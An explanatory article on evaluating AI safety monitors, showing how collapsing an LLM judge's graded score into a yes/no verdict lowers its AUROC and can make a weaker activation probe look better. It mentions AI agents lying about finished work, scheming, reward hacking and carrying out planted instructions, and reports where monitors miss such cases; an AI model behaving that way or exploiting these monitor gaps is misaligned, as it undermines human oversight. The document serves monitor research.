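# How yes/no verdicts from LLM judges distort ROC comparisons of AI monitors

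## What do AI monitors output, and what does an ROC curve measure?

An AI monitor is any system that examines an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags cases for attention, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an agent's false report that it finished a job. Researchers who build monitors usually compare them by a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. A monitor that guesses gets about 0.5, and one that ranks every bad case above every harmless one gets 1.

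That number can be very hard on a monitor whose only output is yes or no. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, solve 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and then asked the same model whether each answer was correct. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, reached an AUROC of 0.858 at picking out the wrong answers. The judge reached 0.873, statistically level with the probe. But that figure comes from the probability that the model put on the word "yes", not from the word it went on to give. Gulati and Wunder left the one-word verdict out of their main comparison, because it gives so many answers the same score and discards most of the ranking. Had they kept only the word, the probe could easily have come out ahead, and a reader might have given up on a judge that tells right answers from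 wrong ones about as well as the probe does. (The bad cases here are wrong maths answers, a long way from an agent misbehaving at work, but the arithmetic is identical.)

### Scores, ratings and verdicts

When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe turns these into one number. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages the sums over the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) scale the result to between 0 and 1 and compare it with a threshold, above which the system can step in. Other designs combine the tokens differently. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) score every token that an agent writes and use the highest score for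 the whole transcript. Either way, the output is a decimal, and two cases rarely get exactly the same one.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess a transcript or an answer, and its output depends on what the developer asks for. Kramár and colleagues' judge returns a decision to flag or not flag, with no threshold to set. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked GPT-5.5 Pro to grade from 0 to 10 how confident it was that another model had lied, and counted 8 or more as a lie. The judge in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and its prompt describes four bands on that scale. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a yes/no question with ratings out of 10 and out of 100.

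A judge can give a score without writing anything. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave their judge two prewritten continuations, one calling a conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and turned the likelihoods it assigned to them into a probability. Gulati and Wunder's similar score, p(YES), is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" divided by the total it assigns to "yes" and "no".

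These formats differ in output resolution, the number of distinct score levels a monitor can give. A verdict has two, a 0–10 grade has eleven, and a probe score or token probability has far more. Resolution depends on how the developer reads the monitor, so it can change even when the underlying model doesn't. Kramár and colleagues use a threshold to turn their probe's decimal score into a yes/no verdict like their judge's. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did the reverse, training probes on the internal states of LLM judges to get a graded confidence for each judgment.

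### Why developers use both

The main reason to use a probe is cost. A probe adds almost no cost because the monitored model has already computed its activations, whereas a judge has to process the whole conversation again. Running a judge as capable as the monitored model over all traffic could double the total cost. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes were over 10,000 times cheaper than the judges they tested, with comparable accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues report a saving of six orders of magnitude.

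A probe needs activations and labelled examples, but a company that rents a model through an API usually can't see its activations. Zhang and colleagues got round this by replaying Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that instead. This workaround is limited because the activations come from a model that is reading about the behaviour, not producing it. A judge needs only the text and no training set, while a probe can fail badly on cases unlike those it was trained on. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks inside very long ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as a judge, missed 6%. Better probe designs closed that gap, but the broader risk of failing on unfamiliar data remains. When Gulati and Wunder moved their probes to a different maths dataset (under somewhat different running conditions),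 the judge's p(YES) outperformed them in five of six comparisons.

The labels don't have to be expensive, though. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and grade their training examples, and as few as 32 samples from the setting where the probe would run noticeably improved its performance.

Many developers will want to combine a probe with an LLM judge, for example in a cascade where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the judge. Kramár and colleagues' cascade had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost, although the error bars are wide. Developers still have to choose which probe and judge to use, which means comparing a monitor that returns decimals with one that may return a single word.

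### Building an ROC curve by hand

Suppose a probe scores ten transcripts, and a careful human review finds that four are bad and six are harmless. The monitor flags every transcript that scores at or above the threshold. Each row below uses an invented score and shows what happens when the threshold is set to it.

| Score | What the case was | Bad cases flagged (TPR) | Harmless cases flagged (FPR) |
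|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | bad | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.85 | harmless | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.80 | bad | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.71 | bad | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.60 | one bad, one harmless | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.45 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.33 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.20 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.08 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag, or 1 minus the FPR. Doctors call the TPR sensitivity and the TNR specificity. At a threshold of 0.71, this probe has a TPR of 0.75, an FPR of 0.17 and a TNR of 0.83.

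Lowering the threshold to 0.60 catches the last bad case but adds a second false alarm. The pair of FPR and TPR at the developer's chosen threshold is the monitor's operating point. A test that gives only positive or negative results has a single such pair, as the radiologists' guide *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004) points out, because it has no threshold to move.

The ROC curve plots all these pairs, with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side. It starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so high that the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold comes down, each newly flagged bad case moves the curve up by a quarter, and each newly flagged harmless case moves it right by a sixth. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) describes the staircase shape this produces. The only exception is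 at 0.60, where a bad case and a harmless case have the same score, so the curve slants up and to the right. The curve ends in the upper right corner, where the monitor flags everything. A monitor that guessed would follow the straight diagonal between these corners, which has an area of 0.5 under it.

### The area is a count of pairs

The area under the hand-built curve is the sum of three pieces. Over the first sixth of the width, the curve is at a height of 1/4, which gives an area of 1/24. Over the second sixth, it rises in a straight line from 3/4 to 1, averaging 7/8, which gives 7/48. Over the remaining four sixths, it stays at 1, which gives 2/3. The total is 41/48, or 0.854.

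We can also get this number by pairing each of the four bad cases with each of the six harmless ones and finding the fraction of the 24 pairs in which the bad case has the higher score. This method is the better one to remember.

- The bad case at 0.92 beats all six harmless cases.
- Those at 0.80 and 0.71 beat five each, losing only to the harmless case at 0.85.
- The one at 0.60 beats four, loses to 0.85, and ties with the harmless case that also scored 0.60.

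So there are 20 wins, 3 losses and one tie. Counting the tie as half a win gives 20.5 out of 24, which is again 0.854.

The two methods agree for a simple reason. Each harmless case takes up a column of the plot one sixth wide, and each bad case a row one quarter high, so the square divides into 24 cells, one for each pair. A cell lies under the curve if the bad case in that pair won and above it if the bad case lost. The slanted line cuts the tied cell exactly in half. For activation monitors Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes the same thing as a formula:

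AUROC = P(bad case scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Here each probability refers to one bad and one harmless case drawn at random.

A tie counts as half a point because full credit or no credit would misrate a useless monitor. If a monitor gives every case the same score, every pair is a tie. Full credit would give it a perfect 1 and no credit would give it 0, while half credit gives it 0.5, the same as guessing. Settling each tie with a coin flip would also give 0.5 on average. Software often computes the same figure from the Mann–Whitney rank statistic, where, as Dowd and colleagues explain, tied cases share the average of their ranks.

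The single tie in the example hardly changes the AUROC, which would have been 0.875 if the tied bad case had scored 0.61, and 0.833 if it had scored 0.59. But a monitor with few score levels produces thousands of ties.

### Only the order counts

Squaring all ten scores, or multiplying them by a hundred, doesn't change the order of any pair, so the AUROC stays at 0.854. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the mix of bad and harmless cases, provided that each kind keeps the same distribution of scores. Monitors can therefore be compared without a common scale, even when a probe outputs a decimal and a judge gives a grade out of 10. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* runs the same library function on both. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) relies on the same property when it replaces one judge with another, because a harsher or milder judge shifts all the scores without changing the AUROC, as long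 as their order stays the same.

AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, meaning whether about 80% of the cases that score 0.8 are bad. A monitor that gave every bad case 0.02 and every harmless case 0.01 would have an AUROC of 1, even though its scores would be far too low for the bad cases if read as probabilities. In practice, too, judges can differ in accuracy but have similar calibration, as Radharapu and colleagues found when they compared fine-tuned judges with their untuned versions.

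Because AUROC covers every threshold, a badly chosen one doesn't lower a monitor's score. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold of one of their probes so that it flagged 1% of ordinary text, then tested it on models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. Its balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, was 0.52, about the same as guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75. The probe ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, and the threshold was probably wrong for these models.

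The drawback of AUROC is that a real monitor runs at one threshold, usually one with very few false alarms, while most of the area under the curve lies at higher false-alarm rates. One of Gao's activation monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, caught none of 38 cases in which an agent carried out a planted instruction. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 19% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless turns, 57% at 2%, and all of them at 5%.

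Partial AUROC is meant to summarise only the part of the curve that will be used, still as a single number. It is the area over a limited range of FPR, usually the low end. The radiologists' guide recommends dividing this area by the largest value possible over that range, so that a perfect monitor again gets 1. In the ten-case example, the area up to an FPR of one sixth is 1/24 out of a possible 1/6, or 0.25, compared with 0.854 over the full curve. The standardised figure is the average TPR over the chosen range, so a partial AUROC quoted without its range is close to meaningless.

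## What happens to AUROC when a judge only answers yes or no?

Suppose the developer in the ten-transcript example sees only whether each transcript reached 0.71, not the probe's scores. Four transcripts get a yes (three bad, one harmless) and six get a no (one bad, five harmless). This gives one point on the ROC plot, at an FPR of 0.17 and a TPR of 0.75. The plot also includes the lower left corner, where nothing is flagged, and the upper right corner, where everything is. Standard software connects these three points with straight lines, and the area under them is 0.792. With the scores, the area was 0.854 for the same probe and transcripts.

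### The area under two straight lines

To the left of the point, the area is a triangle of width FPR and height TPR, which comes to ½ × FPR × TPR. To the right is a trapezium of width 1 − FPR whose sides have heights TPR and 1, so its area is ½ × (1 − FPR) × (1 + TPR). When we add the two, the products of FPR and TPR cancel:

AUROC = ½ × (1 + TPR − FPR) = (TPR + TNR) / 2

When a judge only answers yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Counting pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript gives the same answer. A pair is a win if only the harmful transcript got a yes, a loss if only the harmless one did, and a tie if both got the same verdict. The ten transcripts give 15 wins, 8 ties and 1 loss. With each tie counted as half a win, the total is 19 out of 24, or 0.792. The full scores produced only one tie.

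Balanced accuracy is a reasonable measure of a yes/no judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges that measure how often a model misbehaves. If a share x of responses is bad, the judge flags TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) of them all. So when two models truly differ by 10 percentage points, the measured difference is 10 × (TPR − FPR) points. TPR − FPR is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

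Balanced accuracy suits monitoring less well because it gives the two error rates equal weight. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, judge A flags 25% of bad responses and 2.5% of harmless ones, while judge B flags 20% of bad responses and no harmless ones. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 to B's 0.60. If one transcript in a thousand were bad, then in every 100,000 transcripts A would catch five more bad ones than B but raise about 2,500 more false alarms.

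Still, an AUROC comparison between two yes/no judges at least limits both in the same way. The comparison becomes unfair when only one of the monitors gives a score.

### Ties without credit

People often describe AUROC as the chance that a random bad case outscores a random harmless one. Read literally, that gives a tie nothing. For a probe the difference hardly matters, but for a verdict it is large, as Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows. Under the literal definition only wins count, and the area is

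strict AUROC = TPR × TNR

Muschelli's example has 169 cases. The test says yes to 50 of the 85 bad ones and to 32 of the 84 harmless ones, so the TPR is 0.588 and the TNR is 0.619. Their product is 0.364 and their average is 0.604. (One line of the printed working adds half of 102/169 to the 0.364, which would make 0.666. That fraction is the test's overall accuracy. The chance of a tie is 0.479, and adding half of that does give 0.604, the figure that the paper's simulation and most of the software produce.)

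Muschelli ran the same table through common statistical packages:

| Software | AUROC reported | Curve drawn |
|---|---|---|
| R: caTools | 0.604 | not shown |
| R: ROCR, pROC | 0.604 | straight lines |
| R: fbroc (default setting) | 0.604 | step |
| Python: scikit-learn | 0.604 | straight lines |
| SAS: proc logistic | 0.604 | straight lines |
| Stata: roctab | 0.604 | not shown |
| Stata: rocreg | 0.364 | step |

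Two Stata commands give AUROCs that differ by 0.24 on the same data. The R package fbroc prints the AUROC under one definition and plots the curve under the other. Muschelli tested specific versions of this software, and later releases may behave differently.

A strict AUROC of 0.364 is better than guessing, even though it is below 0.5. Under the strict definition, a judge that says yes to a random half of all cases gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 0.5 no longer represents chance. Muschelli accepts values below 0.5 as a drawback of this definition.

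Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, score each pair 1, ½ or 0, with ½ for a tie, and show that the average equals the area under the straight lines. Recent work on language models uses the same rule. For example, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) includes the half point for equal scores in its formula. So when a current paper gives an AUROC for a judge that only answered yes or no, the number is very probably the judge's balanced accuracy.

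### What the discarded order was worth

A yes/no verdict often comes from applying a threshold to a score. A language model that always writes the more likely of "yes" and "no" outputs "yes" when p(YES) is above one half, and a developer who turns a 0–10 grade into a flag also applies a threshold, at a different value. In these cases, we can calculate exactly how much AUROC the threshold removes.

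Sort the pairs of one bad and one harmless case by the verdicts they got. If the bad case got a yes and the harmless one a no, the bad case also had the higher score, so the pair earns a full point either way. If it went the other way round, the pair earns nothing either way. Only pairs with matching verdicts differ. Both cases get a yes in a share TPR × FPR of pairs, and both get a no in a share (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). The verdict earns half a point for each of these. The score earns whatever its AUROC is within that group; call these A_yes and A_no. Therefore

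loss = TPR × FPR × (A_yes − ½) + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR) × (A_no − ½)

In the ten transcripts, the yes group has three bad cases and one harmless one. The harmless case (0.85) outscores two of the three bad ones, so A_yes is only 1/3, which is worse than chance. In the no group, the bad case (0.60) outscores four harmless cases and ties with the fifth, so A_no is 0.9. The formula gives 3/24 × (−1/6) + 5/24 × 0.4 = 0.0625, which is the drop in AUROC from 0.854 to 0.792.

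The loss in AUROC is the area on the plot between the full curve and the two straight lines. It can't exceed half the share of tied pairs, so it can be largest for a judge that rarely says yes. If a judge flags 10% of bad cases and no harmless ones, 90% of pairs are ties, and reducing its scores to yes or no could lower its AUROC by up to 0.45. A developer may want such a judge, since it never raises a false alarm.

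The loss is zero if the verdict perfectly separates bad from harmless, because then no pair ties. It is also zero if the score carries no information beyond the verdict, so that A_yes and A_no are both one half, or if a gain in one group cancels a loss in the other.

Keeping only the verdict can even raise AUROC. A judge might give real attacks a suspicion of 0.8 and harmless security drills 0.99. If it flags 90% of bad cases and 10% of harmless ones, every flagged drill outscores every flagged attack, and the order among unflagged cases is random, its score has an AUROC of 0.855 and its verdict 0.9. The verdict does better because it discards the order among flagged cases, which was wrong. Scott, Niranjan and Prager (1998) plot a similarly uneven ROC curve in *Realisable Classifiers*. They fitted a linear model to data in which the two classes alternate along a single feature, and the curve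 climbs in steps that sag below the lines joining its best points. If a curve never gets steeper from left to right, it has no such sags, and keeping only the verdict can't raise AUROC.

In practice, reducing graded scores to yes/no usually seems to lower AUROC. Mbizvo and Larner (2021), in *ROC plot and AUC with binary classifiers*, concluded from cognitive screening tests that this reduction can lead to an underestimate of a test's AUROC. For one of Gulati and Wunder's maths judges, the drop was 0.29.

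The formula assumes that the verdict came from the score. If a developer asks for a yes or no in one prompt and a grade in another, the judge may answer yes for a transcript that it grades as mild. The difference between the two AUROCs then reflects both the answer format and a change in the judgement itself.

### Verdicts drawn at random

Many developers don't take the likelier word. They let the model sample its answer, so that a transcript with a p(YES) of 0.7 gets a yes on about seven runs in ten. Write p for the chance of a yes on a given case. The expected TPR is the average p over the bad cases and the expected FPR is the average p over the harmless ones. Putting these into the balanced-accuracy identity gives

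AUROC = ½ + ½ × (mean p on bad cases − mean p on harmless cases)

The loss formula above no longer applies, because sampling can reverse a pair as well as tie it. A bad case with a score of 0.7 may get a no while a harmless case with a score of 0.4 gets a yes. On average, that pair is worth ½ + ½ × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65 points, compared with 1 point if the cases are ranked by the score itself.

When yes/no verdicts are sampled, AUROC depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The earlier monitor that scored every bad case 0.02 and every harmless case 0.01 had an AUROC of 1, but verdicts sampled using those scores as the probability of a yes have an expected AUROC of 0.505. Always taking the more likely answer would be no better, because every verdict would be no and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

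Sampling the verdict can give a higher or lower AUROC than taking the likelier word, depending on p, the judge's probability of saying yes. If p is 0.9 on bad cases and 0.1 on harmless ones, sampling gives an AUROC of 0.9 and the likelier word gives 1. If p is 0.4 and 0.1, sampling gives 0.65 and the likelier word gives 0.5. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can therefore change a judge's reported AUROC even when the judge orders the cases the same way. Sampling also makes the result vary between runs. If a test set has 50 bad cases, each with a p of 0.5, the measured TPR will typically shift by about 7 percentage points from one run to the next.

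### How a weaker probe comes out ahead

Two hypothetical monitors illustrate the effect on a comparison. Suppose the judge's internal evidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless cases and mean 2 for bad ones. The difference between a random bad case and a random harmless one then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The bad case scores higher with probability Φ(2/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, so the AUROC is 0.921. Gulati and Wunder prove the general form of this result.

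If the judge can say only yes or no, with the cut halfway between the two means, it catches 84.1% of bad cases and clears 84.1% of harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.841. About 27% of pairs are now tied because both cases get the same verdict. Ranking by the underlying evidence would order 80% of those pairs correctly, but AUROC gives only 50% credit for them because it counts each tie as half correct.

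The midpoint is the best case because no other cut gives these two bell curves a higher balanced accuracy. If the developer wants few false alarms and sets the cut at an FPR of 1%, the judge catches 37% of bad cases and its AUROC falls to 0.681. About 63% of pairs are then ties, nearly all between two cases that got a no.

The competing probe is worse than the judge, because its bell curves are only 1.5 standard deviations apart and it catches fewer bad cases at any given FPR than the judge's evidence would. But the probe outputs a decimal, and its AUROC is 0.856, higher than either verdict's. At the midpoint judge's FPR of 0.159, the probe catches 69% of bad cases and the judge catches 84%. At an FPR of 1%, the probe catches 20% and the stricter judge catches 37%. A reader who went by AUROC would choose the worse monitor in both comparisons. The AUROC gap is wider in the second, where the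 developer had set the judge up more carefully for real use.

The probe could be much weaker and still have the higher AUROC. It matches the AUROC of a midpoint verdict with about 71% of the judge's separation (exactly 1/√2), however good the judge is. A probe with a separation of 0.67 matches the AUROC of the verdict at 1% FPR, even though it would catch fewer than 5% of bad cases at that FPR.

Real scores are often more clustered than the equal bell curves assumed here, but the reversal doesn't depend on that assumption. It happens whenever reducing the judge's scores to yes or no lowers its AUROC by more than its original lead over the probe.

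### Do the points on the line exist?

Muschelli objects to the straight lines from the observed point to each corner because they suggest that a yes/no test could run at all the rates in between, when only one pair of rates was observed. Muschelli would rather draw a step that stays at zero up to the observed FPR, jumps to the observed TPR and runs flat to the right-hand edge. The area under this step is the strict AUROC.

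The argument for the lines comes from Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis, which Muschelli quotes at length. Tied cases could fall in any order, from the best, with all the bad ones first, to the worst, with all the bad ones last. Fawcett argues that the curve "should represent the expected performance of the classifier", which is the average of the two. Ties can also get full credit or none, but *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) calls both approaches "not-so-common". Full credit would be a poor choice for verdicts because it would give the midpoint judge an AUROC of 0.975, well above the 0.921 it gets from its complete evidence.

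There is also a practical argument, which I think settles most of the matter in Fawcett's favour.

Scott, Niranjan and Prager prove that randomly choosing which of two classifiers to use for each case can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the ROC plot. For example, choosing between classifiers with FPRs of 0.3 and 0.5 by tossing a fair coin gives an expected FPR of 0.4. When they tested the method on 5,000 new cases, the rates fell along the predicted line, apart from slight jaggedness due to chance.

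With a yes/no judge, the second classifier sits at a corner of the ROC plot, where it flags either nothing or everything. A developer who wants half as many false alarms can act on a random half of the judge's yeses, which also halves the catches. One who wants more catches can also flag a random share of the noes. In practice, a team that has time to check only half of the flagged transcripts, and no way to rank them, will check an arbitrary half. Gulati and Wunder similarly handle ties at the edge of a review budget by averaging over random choices.

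Muschelli's best counterexample is a four-level test whose ROC curve almost coincides with that of the yes/no test, so the two have nearly the same area when their points are joined by straight lines. Muschelli finds this counterintuitive because only the four-level test offers a real choice of threshold. The loss formula explains why the areas are so close. The published counts give an A_yes of 0.502 and an A_no of 0.498, so the extra levels sort the cases no better than chance. Random mixing would therefore reach practically the same rates as the additional thresholds.

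Random mixing can reach the points on the line, but those points don't necessarily perform well. The table adds mixing to the normal example. Where the table shows a verdict at an FPR other than its own, the figure is what random mixing would achieve.

| Monitor | AUROC, half credit | AUROC, strict | Bad cases caught at 1% FPR | Bad cases caught at 15.9% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, full evidence | 0.921 | 0.921 | 37% | 84% |
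| Judge, verdict at midpoint | 0.841 | 0.708 | 5% | 84% |
| Judge, verdict at 1% FPR | 0.681 | 0.368 | 37% | 47% |
| Weaker probe | 0.856 | 0.856 | 20% | 69% |

A developer who has only the judge's midpoint verdict and can tolerate a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1% is better off with the weaker probe, which catches 20% of bad cases while the judge catches 5%. For that developer, the judge's lower AUROC correctly indicates that it is the worse choice. The lower AUROC is misleading for a developer who accepts the judge's current FPR or can change the judge's threshold some other way.

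The strict definition would tilt the comparison further toward the probe. It lowers the AUROC of the midpoint verdict by another 0.13 and that of the stricter verdict by another 0.31, but it doesn't change the probe's AUROC because the probe has no ties. Muschelli worries that half credit for ties overstates how well a yes/no test performs, while Hanley and McNeil worry that straight lines between a few rating categories underestimate the area under the smooth curve behind them. These concerns are compatible because the first is about what a user can do with the yes/no answer alone, and the second is about how well the rater giving it can tell cases apart. Muschelli also considers straight lines reasonable when a test is continuous underneath and the values in between are possible, as they are for a judge with a readable p(YES).

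Muschelli also suggests cutting the continuous predictor at its own best threshold and comparing the two monitors' TPR and TNR, which avoids drawing lines between ROC points. Cut at its midpoint, the weaker probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.773 against the judge's 0.841, so the judge correctly ranks higher. But the probe would still beat the judge's verdict at 1% FPR, by 0.773 to 0.681, because the two monitors would be running at very different false-alarm rates. Cutting the probe at 1% FPR as well lowers its balanced accuracy to 0.597.

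## How large is the effect in real comparisons of judges and probes?

Gulati and Wunder's maths experiment measures the effect most directly, because it scores the same judge by both p(YES) and a yes/no verdict, and compares both with the same probe. Reducing p(YES) to a verdict lowered the judge's AUROC in all six settings, by 0.15 to 0.29.

### One judging pass, three scores

Besides Qwen2.5 7B, Gulati and Wunder tested two more open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model judged its own answers to the grade-school problems in the GSM8K dataset and to harder problems in the MATH dataset. The test sets held about 1,300 answers for GSM8K and 4,500 to 4,900 for MATH. Gemma got 6% of its GSM8K answers wrong, and Llama got 49% of its MATH answers wrong.

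The probe used the same prompt as the judge. When the model was about to write its verdict, Gulati and Wunder recorded the output of 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) and fed it to a small neural network. They had trained the network on roughly 7,000 answers from the same model and dataset, each labelled right or wrong.

| Model and dataset | Verdict AUROC | p(YES) AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe's lead over the verdict | Part due to collapsing the judge | Part that remains |
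|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.176 | 0.145 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.276 | 0.291 | −0.015 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.268 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.312 | 0.220 | 0.092 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.274 | 0.234 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.343 | 0.174 | 0.169 |

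(Rounding puts the first row out by 0.001.)

Comparing the probe with the judge's yes/no verdict would have shown a large advantage for the probe in every case. On average, about three quarters of that advantage comes from discarding the judge's p(YES).

Qwen2.5 on GSM8K is the case where the ranking reverses. The probe's AUROC is 0.276 higher than the judge's when the judge is scored by its verdict, but 0.015 lower when the judge is scored by p(YES). The 95% interval for the second difference runs from −0.048 to +0.017, so this is a draw. The draw holds only for AUROC, because the probe still caught more of Qwen's errors when only 5% of answers could be reviewed. Gemma on GSM8K is also close to a draw, since the interval for the probe's lead over p(YES) starts at +0.001.

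For Llama, by contrast, p(YES) ranks the model's own answers poorly on both datasets, and the probe still leads by 0.116 on one and 0.169 on the other. The output format explains about half of the apparent gap, and the rest is a real difference in how well p(YES) and the probe pick out wrong answers.

### Why the verdicts did so badly

A yes/no verdict can lose less AUROC than Qwen's did. If Qwen's evidence followed bell curves like those in the previous section, a p(YES) AUROC of 0.873 would correspond to a verdict AUROC of about 0.79 at the best threshold. The actual verdict AUROC was 0.582.

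Repeating this for all six settings gives an unavoidable loss of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with measured losses of 0.15 to 0.29. So if the bell curves are roughly right, a bit over a third of the loss comes from having only two levels, and the rest comes from a badly placed cut. A likely reason for the bad placement is that these models accept nearly all of their own answers. For instance, if Qwen never rejected a correct answer, an AUROC of 0.582 would mean it rejected about 16% of the wrong ones.

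This makes 0.29 a poor guide for a strong, well-prompted judge, because an accurate verdict leaves few ties. In the Gemini tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.3% of ordinary ones. That verdict has an AUROC of 0.956, and the underlying graded score could add at most 0.044. The same judge flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. When the attack prompts are compared with those questions instead, its AUROC is 0.887 and a graded score could add up to 0.10. The effect can be largest on hard cases, which researchers also tend to choose when they want to separate two good monitors.

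The task also differs from monitoring because it involves judging whether answers are correct, not detecting misconduct. A model marking its own maths may have a quite different threshold for a yes verdict from a judge reading another model's transcript, so losses of this size may not carry over to monitoring.

### Is the remaining lead really the probe's?

The last column of the table doesn't cleanly measure what activations add either, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers and p(YES) used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge this and suggest a fairer test, which would train the same kind of classifier on p(YES) and other signals that don't require access to activations.

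One of their side experiments suggests that labels matter a lot. They trained a detector on seven surface features of each solution, such as its length and number of arithmetic symbols. Trained on Llama's GSM8K answers and tested on its MATH answers, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.696 for Llama's own p(YES). Since surface features alone were enough to outperform the judge, some of the probe's lead over that judge may come from equally shallow cues.

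The type of probe also matters. Most monitoring papers use linear probes or something close to them, while this one is a neural network. When Gulati and Wunder tried different configurations of both kinds, the best linear probe trailed the best network by 0.054 to 0.156 in every case. A gap of that size would probably erase the probe's lead over p(YES) in two settings, Gemma on GSM8K and Qwen on MATH. The best linear probe would still have beaten the yes/no verdict in all six settings, so a researcher who compared a mediocre probe with that verdict could have reported that the probe won every time.

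### From yes/no to a rating out of ten

A much larger drop appears in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, which compares judges only with other judges. To choose an answer format, the researchers had three frontier models assess synthetic agent transcripts using four formats: a single yes or no, the average of five separate yes/no answers, a whole number from 1 to 10, and one from 1 to 100.

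The researchers measured partial AUROC over FPRs from 0 to 0.20 and divided the area by 0.20, so a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.1 rather than the 0.5 it would get on full AUROC. A single yes/no verdict scored 0.269, the average of five verdicts scored 0.495, and a rating out of ten scored 0.905. They attribute the first figure to Gemini 2.5 Pro and report the other two alongside it, but they don't say which of their two synthetic datasets the figures cover. A rating from 1 to 100 did about as well as the rating out of ten, which they kept partly because models given a hundred levels tend to choose multiples of five.

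Part of the gain from 0.269 to 0.905 could come from better judgement rather than higher resolution, because the prompt changed along with the scale. One version ended by asking for only YES or NO, the other for only a number from 1 to 10. A judge may weigh a transcript differently when it has to rate suspicion than when it has to decide whether to accuse.

The average of five is the more controlled comparison, since the question stays the same. Averaging five answers gives six possible scores (from no yeses to five), and it nearly doubled the partial AUROC. This also shows that the judge often gave different answers to the same question. If all five answers had always matched, the average would have equalled the single verdict and the partial AUROC wouldn't have changed. But averaging reduces sampling noise as well as adding levels, and the previous section showed that this noise can lower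 a verdict's AUROC by itself, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution either.

### Why partial AUROC can hit a verdict harder

Those numbers are striking partly because of the choice of metric. Suppose a judge's verdicts have an FPR of f and a TPR of t, and the partial AUROC only covers FPRs up to c. If f is greater than c, the judge's only real point lies outside that range, and the partial AUROC measures only the area under part of the straight line from the lower left corner to that point.

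That line has a slope of t/f, so at the cutoff it has reached a height of c × t/f. The area under it is a triangle of width c, or ½ × c × (c × t/f). Dividing by c to normalise gives

normalised partial AUROC = c × t / (2f)

A judge that flags 97% of bad cases and 36% of harmless ones has a respectable ordinary AUROC of 0.805. With a false positive rate cutoff of 0.20, its partial AUROC is 0.20 × 0.97 / 0.72, or 0.269, which matches the figure reported for the single verdict.

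A very cautious judge could get the same score as one that flags too readily. When f is below the cutoff, the area also includes part of the second line, which runs up to the top right corner. A judge that raised no false alarms and caught 19% of bad cases would also get 0.269, with an ordinary AUROC of 0.594.

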